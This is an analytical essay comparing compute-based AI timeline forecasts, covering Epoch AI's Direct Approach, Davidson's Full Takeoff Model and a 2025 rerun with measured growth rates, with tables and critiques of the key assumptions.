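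Their alternative is based on scaling laws, formulas fitted to measurements of how a model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters and data. They assumed that if an expert can't tell a model's long, original output from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human.

1. Take the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. It splits the error in predicting each token (a word or part of a word) into a part that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable, and a part that shrinks with training.
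2. Treat the shrinking part as evidence. It measures how much each token gives away, on average, about whether a model or a human wrote the text.
3. Work out how many tokens an ideal judge would need to be 90% sure. If each token gives away half as much, the judge needs twice as many.
4. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because people miss most of the clues. Epoch AI's median guess is 53.
5. Choose how long the model must escape detection. Epoch AI used 2,000 to 222,000 tokens as its 80% interval, with scientific papers in mind.
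6. Use the scaling law in reverse to find the computation that makes the error small enough.

If the model has to fool the judge for 20,000 tokens, the formulas give a requirement of about 10^35 FLOP with the median slowdown. By the same arithmetic, the judge would need about 400 tokens to spot Chinchilla, an intermediate prediction that someone could check. But Chinchilla used less than 10^24 FLOP, so the 10^35 estimate depends on the scaling law holding for another 11 orders of magnitude.

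The result is an upper bound because a model can be competent without imitating humans well. For example, a program can play Go better than any human and still be easy to tell apart from a human player. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post introducing the method, uses this kind of reasoning to derive a hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP and a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP.

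The bound is also very sensitive to the guesses in steps 4 and 5. With Chinchilla's exponents, making the required text ten times longer raises the computation by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The stated uncertainty about length and slowdown therefore spreads the bound over more than 20 orders of magnitude, about the range Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's model. Their inputs are easier to measure than hers, and they proposed experiments to estimate the slowdown. But Epoch AI took its distributions for both length and slowdown from a poll of its own staff.

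Epoch AI made two more adjustments to turn the bound into a forecast. It first lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, since training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. Cotra had set a similar reduction by hand, but Epoch AI calculated its own from the sizes of past runs. Epoch AI then multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so that 10^35 becomes about 10^32. Epoch AI doesn't derive this fraction from anything, though it's reasonable to expect the true requirement to be below the bound.

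### Where the projections came from

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach as an interactive tool. It has the same four inputs as Cotra's model, but none of the projected values comes from her. Epoch AI called her report the work most similar to its own.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 4×10^17 FLOP in 2023, rising with the speed of the best graphics chips | Re-estimated from Epoch AI's data |
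| Extra gains from specialised chips | Up to 250-fold | New, with the growth rate from a staff poll |
| Largest training run | $61 million in 2023 | Re-estimated from Epoch AI's data |
| Growth in spending | 146% to 246% a year | Re-estimated from Epoch AI's data |
| Ceiling on spending | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output | New, described as tentative |
| Growth of world output | About 1.9% a year | New, from an OECD projection |
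| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | Re-estimated from Epoch AI's data |
| Adjustment for other kinds of AI | Progress about two thirds as fast (median) | New, from a staff poll |
| Limit on algorithmic progress | About 5 orders of magnitude beyond 2023 (median) | New, from a staff poll |

Some of the new values are still close to Cotra's. The median ceiling on spending works out at about $165 billion for 2023, compared with Cotra's $233 billion in 2021. Epoch AI's median adjustment also slows the computer vision trend by about as much as Cotra slowed the ImageNet trend for most of her anchors.

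The growth rates differ far more. Epoch AI's model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, meaning a system that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution if widely used. It gives a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050, compared with 8% and 46% from Cotra's inputs. In 2023, $61 million bought about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, 6.6 orders of magnitude short of 10^32. Epoch AI's central rates for spending and algorithms multiply effective compute by about 5.5 each year, enough to close that gap in nine years even if chips don't improve. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Cotra's projections imply after 2025, closing it would take 16 years.

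### Revisions and objections

Epoch AI revised the tool several times after its release. In July 2023 it added the five-sevenths adjustment and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the computer vision estimate. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century.

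The October 2023 revision is harder to defend. Epoch AI had assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, based on the very largest training runs. It switched to the trend for all significant runs, which it considered sounder, and the central rate went from about 1.6-fold a year to threefold. Since the model is meant to forecast the largest run, the trend for those runs seems the more direct evidence. (The equations in Epoch AI's appendix still have the old values for spending growth, and those for algorithmic progress come from the discarded poll.)

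A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected that the approach makes upper-bound assumptions and then treats the result as an overall view. The author replied that his own distribution was centred near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI likewise said the tool's dates were not its authors' all-things-considered views.

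*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a test like Hadshar's. It replaced Epoch AI's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament's. The Direct Approach model still implied transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's spreadsheet had given a median of about 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs. The Direct Approach model's lower compute requirement probably explains part of the gap, but Hadshar had also replaced the hardware projection.

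### Where disagreement was possible

Davidson's calendar-year and researcher-year versions use none of Cotra's numbers. His computation-based version takes its past and future chip prices and the size of the evolution anchor from her, and it relies on the same Carlsmith estimate of the brain's speed. Its spending assumptions could differ from hers, and did in the conservative case. If Cotra was wrong about prices, Davidson was wrong in the same direction, but the effect on his overall forecast would be small. If prices fall tenfold by 2036 instead of a hundredfold, the 13% in the evolution case becomes about 9%. The computation-based version has less than a third of the weight, so this change can't move the overall 8% by much more than a percentage point.

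The Direct Approach uses the same form of calculation as the 2020 report but sets its own numbers, any of which could have contradicted the report's. Its compute requirement could have come out at 10^27 or 10^45 FLOP, but it fell between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians. Epoch AI's researchers did, however, know her figures when they chose their inputs. The shared form of calculation includes no feedback from AI to research, and Epoch AI acknowledged that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very late dates.

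## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, 2023

None of the forecasts described so far allows for weaker AI systems speeding up progress towards AGI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's calculation to include this effect. He mainly wanted to estimate the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. Epoch AI coded his model as an economic simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, and put it online. The simulation's median date for full automation is 2043, compared with the 2053 he reports for Cotra's model.

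Davidson's target is harder to reach than Cotra's. By AGI he means AI, possibly many systems working together, that can "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably switch to AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Developers also need enough computation to run enough copies to replace the people doing the tasks. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and estimates that automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

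### From effective compute to tasks

The model starts with the same multiplication as Cotra's:

```
effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)
```

Software is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020, and g is a continuous growth rate, so a quantity with a g of 28% doubles every 2.5 years.

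Davidson adds a curve that gives the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform at each level of effective compute. He sets two points on it. His best guess is that AGI takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that AI able to perform 20% of tasks takes 10^32. The ratio between them, four orders of magnitude, is the effective FLOP gap. The model's code sets the other points by dividing the AGI requirement by fixed powers of the gap's seventh root.

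| Share of tasks AI can perform | Units below AGI | Effective compute at the best guess (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 |
| Automation begins | 10.5 | 10^30 |

The largest training run known in mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3×10^24 FLOP. With these settings, effective compute would have to grow by another five and a half orders of magnitude before AI automated anything.

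### How wide is the gap?

Nobody can measure the gap directly, so Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* reviews eight kinds of evidence and scores each from 1 to 5 for how much weight it deserves.

| Evidence | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI requirement itself | An upper limit | 5 |
| Current AI is far from performing 20% of tasks | Tightens the limit | 3 |
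| Some tasks need longer training horizons | More than 5 | 2 |
| AI finds some domains much easier than others | About 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Gains from more computation within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Differences between animal brains | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Partly automating a job is awkward | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The estimate from human brains shows how loose this evidence is. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives about 110 points, which Davidson thinks is enough to get from someone who can do few paid tasks to someone who can do nearly all of them. A network ten times larger also needs about ten times the data, so training it takes about 100 times the computation. But a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that a person with a very low IQ can't,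 so AI may automate many tasks long before it matches people's general ability. Davidson therefore treats the brain comparisons as underestimates.

The horizon evidence comes from Cotra's concept of horizon length. If AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from one-second examples but needed year-long examples for the rest, the gap would be at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson expected a smaller gap and questioned how useful the concept was.

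Davidson's overall estimate of the effective FLOP gap is about 4 orders of magnitude, though he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. His estimate also depends on the training requirement. He favours a gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude if AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it needs 10^38 or more. Cotra's numbers therefore also influence this parameter, which her model doesn't include.

### Research that gets harder

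Cotra's hardware and algorithms improve at set rates. Davidson makes them depend on research, using what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research produces progress but each further gain takes more effort. In simple form:

```
Q = sum of R^λ over all years so far
A = constant × Q^r,   so   g(A) = r × g(Q)
```

- A is the level of technology, either software efficiency or FLOP per dollar.
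- R is the research effort in one year, in dollars adjusted for inflation.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for working in parallel. If it is below 1, doubling the effort in a year less than doubles that year's contribution.
- Q is the cumulative research effort after that penalty.
- r is the return to research: how many times A doubles when Q doubles once.

Economists often write the same model as dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^φ, where r = 1/(1 − φ). Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is 14% more for hardware and 74% more for software with the model's default values.

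To estimate r for hardware, Davidson divided the growth of price-performance by the growth of cumulative research spending. The spending figures come from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Using prices from an appendix to Cotra's report, he estimated r at 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. Using Epoch AI's prices for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, he got 5.2, which became the default. Cumulative research grew by 5.4% a year over that period, so price-performance grew by 28% a year (5.2 × 5.4%). This gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, the same as Cotra had assumed. The model also lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

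The software estimate relies more on Cotra. Davidson started from the ImageNet measurements by Hernandez and Brown, which imply a growth rate of 52%. He estimated research effort from counts of machine learning authors, which had grown by 20% a year in computer vision and about twice as fast in two other fields. Dividing 52% by 20% gives a return of 2.6, but the model's default is 1.25. Davidson followed Cotra in discounting the measured rate, so the parameter partly reflects her judgement, although it looks like a measurement. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

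### What happens after "wake-up"

The model assumes that once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its value and invest as fast as they can. Davidson called his growth rates for this period "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He set growth in worldwide spending on AI chips at 22% a year after looking at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He raised the growth rate for hardware research from about 4% to 17%, using comparisons that included American defence and space research after the war. The rate for software research rises from 20% to 25%.

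Hardware responds slowly to the extra money. If annual research spending suddenly starts to grow at 17%, the cumulative total still consists mostly of past research, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. Davidson worried that this was too conservative, since spending might jump at wake-up.

Training budgets respond much faster, because a developer can use a larger share of the chips that already exist. Up to wake-up, Davidson stays close to Cotra and expects the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion. At that level, the largest run's share of the world's computation could still grow by one or two orders of magnitude. After wake-up, the share roughly doubles each year until it has no more room to grow, and training budgets then grow only as fast as worldwide spending on chips.

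Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year just after wake-up and 0.4 later, before any automation. Davidson reads Cotra's spreadsheet as giving rates of 0.36 at first and 0.26 once spending reaches its ceiling.

Davidson also sets a higher ceiling on training spending than Cotra does. He allows world spending on computation to reach 10% of world output and the largest run to use a tenth of that, or 1% of world output. Some passages of the full report still give an older figure of 30% instead of 10%, which would triple the ceiling. Cotra's limit is 1% of American GDP, or about 0.25% of world output. But Davidson notes that his simulations usually reach AGI before the cost of training runs reaches his ceiling. The higher ceiling matters mainly because spending can keep doubling every three years after it passes Cotra's limit of roughly $200 billion,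 while in Cotra's model growth slows to 3% a year at that point.

### How automation speeds up progress

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on a development version of the model's website, traces the model to two sources: Cotra's framework and economic models of automation such as one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. From the second comes a set of three equations, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI labour. The simulation repeats the same steps at short intervals:

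1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and dollars to get the effective compute of the largest run.
2. Use the curve to find which tasks AI can now perform.
3. Hand those tasks to AI if there is enough computation to run it, and move the people to the remaining tasks at once.
4. Calculate the output of goods and of research.
5. Update software, chips, capital and training budgets, then start again.

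How much a given amount of automation helps depends on how well plentiful AI labour on some tasks can make up for scarce human labour on others. Davidson gives a range for the increase in output when AI automates a share x of tasks:

```
smallest increase = 1 / (1 − x)
largest increase  = (1 / (1 − x))^3
```

If x is one half, AI automates half the tasks, and the people who did them can move to the other half, doubling the labour on each remaining task. Output doubles as long as AI matches that increase on the automated tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, output rises at most eightfold, because people still have to do the rest. The exponent of 3, which sets this limit, is a guess about the strength of the bottleneck.

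The same rule applies to research. If investors double the research effort and AI doubles it again, the total quadruples. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute and allows AI to automate more tasks. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, and training budgets grow with it. Davidson assumed that research tasks are slightly easier to automate than the average task, so AI research speeds up before the rest of the economy does.

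The need for machines and buildings limits the feedback. Davidson guesses that with unlimited AGI but no additional capital, output would rise only about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. The need for computers to run experiments can hold back software research in the same way.

In the best-guess run, takeoff would last about 12 years with human investment alone, but automation shortens it to about five. The Monte Carlo analysis repeats the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and its median takeoff lasts about three years. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared this kind of takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is far too steep even without sudden drops.

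### What Davidson kept from Cotra

In the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson identifies two major changes to Cotra's model: the research equations and the automation of tasks before AGI. Much of the rest of his model has a direct counterpart in her report.

| Component | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Kind of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | Distribution with a median near 10^35 FLOP | The same distribution, moved up to about 10^36 | Adjusted value |
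| Speed of the finished system | 10^16 FLOP per second | 10^16 FLOP per second | Same value |
| Cost of the largest run in 2030 | About $4 billion | About $4 billion | Same value |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles 5.2 times per doubling of research | New equation, Epoch AI's price data |
| Algorithms | Efficiency doubles every 2 to 3 years | Doubles 1.25 times per doubling of research | New equation, same data and a similar discount |
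| Ceiling on the largest run | 1% of American GDP | 1% of world GDP | Same rule, larger economy |
| AI that falls short of AGI | No effect | Speeds up research and the economy | New |

Davidson says he used "the same distribution" for the training requirement as the 2020 report, but he raised every requirement tenfold because AGI is probably harder to build than transformative AI. He also cut from 10% to 4% the probability that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little.

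The two changes roughly cancel. By Davidson's figures for Cotra's model, a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by two to four years. If he spread the freed 6% evenly over the other requirements, Cotra's 46% chance by 2050 would become 49%, which would make the median perhaps two or three years earlier. So it's fair to attribute the ten-year shift to the new structure, although the targets still differ.

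### From 2053 to 2043

Davidson gives three reasons for the earlier median, and estimates the size of each for his best-guess requirement of 10^36 FLOP.

- Automation speeds up hardware and software research and makes the economy grow faster: about six years.
- Spending on the largest run grows faster and reaches a higher level: about two years.
- Developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the trained system think for longer: about five years.

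The last of these depends on how much computation will be available to run AI. On Davidson's assumptions, a world that could carry out a training run of 10^36 FLOP could also run about 10 trillion copies of the trained model. Developers could use some of that computation to improve a weaker system, for example by having it produce many answers and pick the best. OpenAI had found that choosing among 100 solutions improved a model's results in mathematics as much as making it 30 times larger. Davidson thought such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, or possibly more.

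The three effects add up to 13 years, more than the actual shift. The model also contains delays that Cotra's lacks, and the best-guess run isn't the same thing as the median. Without the option of longer thinking, his comparison looks like this:

| Requirement for AGI (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's model | Full Takeoff Model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
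| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

(The last row's dates are 12 years apart, so either a date or the stated shift must be wrong.)

Longer thinking moves the best-guess run from 2044 to about 2040, the date that users of the online model usually quote. The Monte Carlo median of 2043 is a different quantity. It includes requirements far above 10^36 FLOP, and some runs never reach full automation this century. The simulations also have a narrower gap, with a median of 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, and this removed many of the wide gaps. He didn't redraw the training requirement, since Cotra had already reduced the probability of low values and he would have counted the same evidence twice. (The website's description gives a median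 of 2045, apparently from another version of the model.)

If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a narrower gap makes takeoff shorter but AGI later, because AI needs more computation to perform its first 20% of tasks and so starts helping with research later. When Davidson held the requirement fixed and shortened takeoff by two years, AGI was delayed by about three years.

The new structure changes the late dates far more than the early ones. The Monte Carlo analysis gives a 10% chance of full automation by late 2029, close to Cotra's 8% by 2030. But it reaches 80% by 2070, while Cotra's model reaches 78% by 2100. The late dates move more because a very high requirement leaves decades for partly automated research to speed up progress, whereas with a low requirement AGI arrives before this feedback has much effect.

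### Reviews and replies

One of Davidson's reviewers wrote, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, that the model was close to the best this kind of analysis could do, but expected reality to differ a lot from it. The most serious objection was that progress within one game, such as Go, is weak evidence of the size of the effective FLOP gap, which depends on how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest one. The reviewer also thought that several of the estimates were lower bounds, so Davidson should use the highest of them rather than an average.

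This objection seems right. Averaging lower bounds of 2 and 5 gives a number below 5, which the second bound rules out. The reviewer suggested picturing the tasks as a landscape under a rising flood, with tasks that are harder for AI on higher ground. Davidson includes that picture in the published report and gives differences between domains more weight than progress within them, but he still uses a weighted average. A wider gap would make takeoff slower and AGI earlier.

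The reviewer also questioned whether hardware and software simply multiply. In one set of experiments, the advantage of transformers (the design behind current language models) over an older type of network grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern holds from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the usual calculation understates the gain from this one change by a factor of about 150. The version under review had the option of longer thinking turned off, and the reviewer urged Davidson to turn it on. In his published summary, Davidson lists this option among the reasons for the median of 2043.

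Another critic examined the curve that links computation to tasks. Because the code measures every point in units of the gap, raising the requirement for AGI while keeping the 20% point fixed makes the earliest tasks easier to automate. For example, if AGI needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36 and the 20% point stays at 10^32, wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner. Learning that the last tasks are harder gives no obvious reason to think the first ones are easier.

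The critic rewrote the curve to remove this effect and tried the opposite case, in which AGI needs hardly more computation than the 20% point. AGI then arrived 3.4 years earlier than in the best-guess run, compared with a little over one year earlier on Davidson's curve. Davidson's finding that slower takeoff means earlier AGI therefore depends partly on how he filled in the curve and partly on the real effect of AI helping with research.

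Other objections point to later dates. One reviewer argued that adding researchers helps less than the default penalty implies, and that a larger penalty would move the best-guess date from 2040 to 2045. The same reviewer worried about the supply of good training data and a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Davidson's summary lists data as a missing input, but he thought including it could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more. He also acknowledged that the model ignores delays in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks. In his personal forecast, he made takeoff about 30% longer for such reasons, but added about 10 percentage points to the chance that it lasts less than a year.

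### Kokotajlo's lower requirement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped Davidson explain the model, praised it highly but disagreed with its central number, the requirement of 10^36 FLOP. He suggested 3×10^29 instead, the median he had in mind in 2021 when he used Cotra's framework to write a story about the next five years. That figure is between the medians of her lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

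He also proposed two optional changes. The first doubles the return to software research to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. The second narrows the gap from four orders of magnitude to two, since a lower requirement leaves less room for it. With all three changes, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028, about 12 years before the best-guess date of 2040. Some of that difference comes from the software change rather than the lower requirement.

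The reviewer who questioned the gap also doubted Cotra's brain comparison, and wouldn't have been surprised if an artificial network could match the brain with 1% as many connections. Under Cotra's formula, a network 100 times smaller would lower the training requirement by three to four orders of magnitude.

Davidson ranked the training requirement as the most important input for takeoff speed, and reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a lower median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP. In that run, the median date for full automation is 2034 and takeoff lasts under two years. Lowering the requirement inherited from Cotra by five orders of magnitude moves the median date by about ten years, as much as everything he added to her model.

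## The Full Takeoff Model rerun with measured growth rates, 2025

Davidson's simulation used growth rates projected from evidence up to about 2022. By 2025 Epoch AI had newer measurements of how fast spending was growing and chips and algorithms were improving, and *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put them into the online version of the model. Scott Alexander names John Crox as the author in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective, and his description of Crox's work matches the update.

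Crox kept Davidson's target, AI that could readily perform all the cognitive tasks people were paid for in 2020. Besides raising the growth rates, he lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 effective FLOP, because he thought existing systems could already do a little AI research. He ran each change separately and then both together.

| Growth rates | Training requirement (effective FLOP) | Full automation |
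|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | 10^36 | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's | 10^36 | Late 2034 |
| Davidson's | 2×10^32 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's | 2×10^32 | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement shortens the timeline by eight years at Davidson's growth rates but only six at Epoch AI's, since each order of magnitude takes less time when growth is faster. For the same reason, faster growth shortens it by about five years with the old requirement and three or four with the new one. Crox attributes about half of the total shift to growth, which he considers the uncontroversial change. His own runs suggest between a third and a half, so the lower requirement, which is more debatable, accounts for most of the shift.

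With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, Davidson's model puts AGI in late 2034. Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 with these rates, but that date comes from a set of scenarios that also use the lower requirement.

Alexander also claims that correcting the growth rates would have made Cotra's forecast look prescient. Her median requirement was near 10^35 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest run of 2020. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth he cites, closing that gap takes about 11 years, which gives a date of 2031. But Cotra also capped algorithmic progress, at a thousandfold for her medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach that cap in 2026 and the date moves to about 2035, so she would have needed a higher cap as well as a higher growth rate to get Alexander's result.

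### Putting growth rates into a model that calculates them

Davidson's simulation calculates algorithmic progress from research inputs, so Crox couldn't enter its growth rate directly. Instead, he raised the growth of those inputs until the model produced roughly the progress Epoch AI had measured.

| Setting (growth per year) | Original | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips used for training | 55% | 150% |
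| The same share after wake-up | 110% | 150% |
| Resources for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Labour and computation for software research | 18% | 140% |

He left the return to software research at 1.25, a value he thought Epoch AI's research supported. With that return, if research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, software improves about threefold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

It's hard to believe that the inputs grow this fast, because over eight years they would increase about a thousandfold, which is possible for computation but not for researchers. The same progress could instead come from a higher return. Davidson had estimated that research effort in computer vision grew by 20% a year, and threefold progress from that would require a return of about 6. Both versions fit the past equally well, but a higher return makes the feedback stronger once AI starts doing research, so Crox's choice of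 faster input growth is the more cautious one.

He modeled all the extra growth in spending as a rise in the share of chips used for training, since the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much. The simulation limits that share to 10%, which is probably one reason faster growth alone doesn't bring the date closer than late 2034. If effective compute grew a constant 12-fold a year, it would pass 10^36 in early 2033 even without any help from AI.

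### A requirement worked back from existing systems

Cotra and Davidson estimated the requirement from the brain and then asked how far away it was. Crox started from the systems of late 2024 and added the distance he thought remained:

```
requirement = effective compute of current systems × remaining gap
            ≈ 10^27 × 10^5.3
            ≈ 2×10^32 effective FLOP
```

The 10^27 figure is a rough estimate. Meta had published the size of its Llama 3.1 405B model, and the usual formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) gives about 3×10^25 FLOP. Crox multiplied this by three for each year since 2022 to account for better algorithms, and got 5×10^26. He guessed the number of parameters in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the prices the companies charged, which led to estimates of 10^27 and 5×10^26 respectively.

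He then assumed that these systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a range of 1% to 10%. He admits that the evidence for this is weak. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, found in July 2024 that the best models did tasks about as well as a fairly good researcher working for half an hour. In November, newer models matched people who had about four hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, although people gained far more from extra time. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI agreed that software engineering would drive automation in the near term but disagreed about when it would become significant.

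None of this measures a share of tasks. A model can match four hours of human work on a self-contained problem and still be unable to take over any complete part of a researcher's job. Crox offers a sanity check based on Davidson's weighting of tasks by pay. If AI can do 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, an employer should be willing to pay roughly $500 a month for it. Crox thinks the true figure is probably higher. At 2.5%, the employer should be willing to pay about $1,000 a month. That is believable for a leading AI company, but being willing to pay for a helpful tool is different from being willing to do without 2.5% of the staff.

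The result isn't very sensitive to this number within Crox's range. If current systems automate 1% instead of 2.5%, the requirement rises to between 5×10^32 and 10^33, which delays the date by four to eight months at 12-fold growth. Crox says a share of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially.

The remaining gap, which comes from Davidson, matters more. His central estimate was four orders of magnitude between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Crox adds two more for the stretch from 1% to 20%. Those two follow from the fixed spacing in Davidson's code, which places the start of automation one and a half times as far below AGI as the 20% point, and have no separate evidence behind them.

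Crox's 2.5% refers to AI research, but he calculates the requirement for the whole economy, which Davidson assumed would be harder to automate. In the model, AI can do about 20% of AI research tasks when it can do only 6% of all tasks. Crox responds that AI able to do all AI research would improve algorithms so quickly that it could soon do everything else. In his run, effective compute grows by six or seven orders of magnitude within a year of that point.

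Correcting another problem would make the date earlier. Davidson favoured a gap of two to three orders of magnitude for a requirement of 10^30 FLOP. Crox lowers the requirement but keeps the gap at four. Interpolating between Davidson's values and repeating the calculation until it converges gives a gap of about 2.6 orders of magnitude and a requirement of about 3×10^30 FLOP, nearly two orders of magnitude lower than Crox's figure.

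In Davidson's runs, a wider gap made AGI come earlier. But Crox works back from current systems and holds their position fixed, so a wider gap raises the requirement and makes AGI come later.

The calculation also does not depend on the brain. If o1 actually used 10^26 or 10^28 effective FLOP, the requirement would change by the same factor, and the time left would still be the gap divided by the growth rate. Crox's figure of 2×10^32 lies between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians, but he used neither to reach it.

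### Runs and scenarios

Crox's headline date of 2030 doesn't come from any of the four runs. He also built three scenarios in a spreadsheet, where he could set the growth of each input year by year.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 systems can automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap between 1% and 100% automation (orders of magnitude) | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
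| Growth of physical computation | Stays at its current rate | Slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year | Slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Stays at 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year, later slowing to about 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold a year |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | 2035 |

The 2030 figure is apparently the simple average of these three dates, which gives each a third of the weight. Crox designed the outer two as extremes, one using the most favourable value of every input and the other the least favourable, so 2030 shouldn't be read as the middle of a probability distribution.

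He slowed growth in the central scenario because continuing the trend would become too expensive. By about 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again on running the finished models. In the conservative scenario, investment nearly collapses, and a data centre for training the systems of 2035 costs only about $15 billion.

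The spreadsheet leaves out the economic simulation, including nearly all of the feedback from AI to research. Crox adds a speed-up by hand in the last year before full automation. This simplification is reasonable because the feedback also arrives late in his updated run. Research barely accelerates until 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of it. After that, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years, compared with five between 2022 and 2028.

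So the feedback that Davidson added to Cotra's model now has little influence on when full automation arrives, though it has a large influence on what follows. Crox estimates that it brings the central date forward by one or two years and that AI would reach full automation by 2030 without it. (The training run he has in mind for 2029 would use about 5×10^31 effective FLOP, which is only a quarter of his own requirement.)

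Davidson's earlier simulations provide a rough check on Crox's run that changes only the requirement. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* reports that the online model's aggressive setting, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, gives a median date of late 2033 and about a 28% chance of full automation before 2030. Crox gets 2032 with a requirement twenty times higher. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because Crox's comes from a single run and the other is the median of many. On the original settings, the single run also gave a date about three years earlier than the median.

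### Expected and measured growth

Crox says effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original simulation. Alexander puts these rates at 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold.

| Input | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
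| Effective compute, Crox | 2.5-fold | 12-fold |
| Effective compute, Alexander | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The expected rates for spending and algorithms come from the original settings that Crox lists, with Alexander's 1.3 as the upper figure for algorithms. The expected rate for hardware is Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years.)

Hardware probably explains most of the difference between the two expected totals. On the original settings, the growth rates for spending and algorithms multiply to about 2.4, so Crox's total of 2.5 includes almost no improvement in chips. If chips improve at the rate Cotra assumed, the total becomes 3.1, or 3.3 with Alexander's figure for algorithms. The rest of the difference may be a mistake, since Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation alone.

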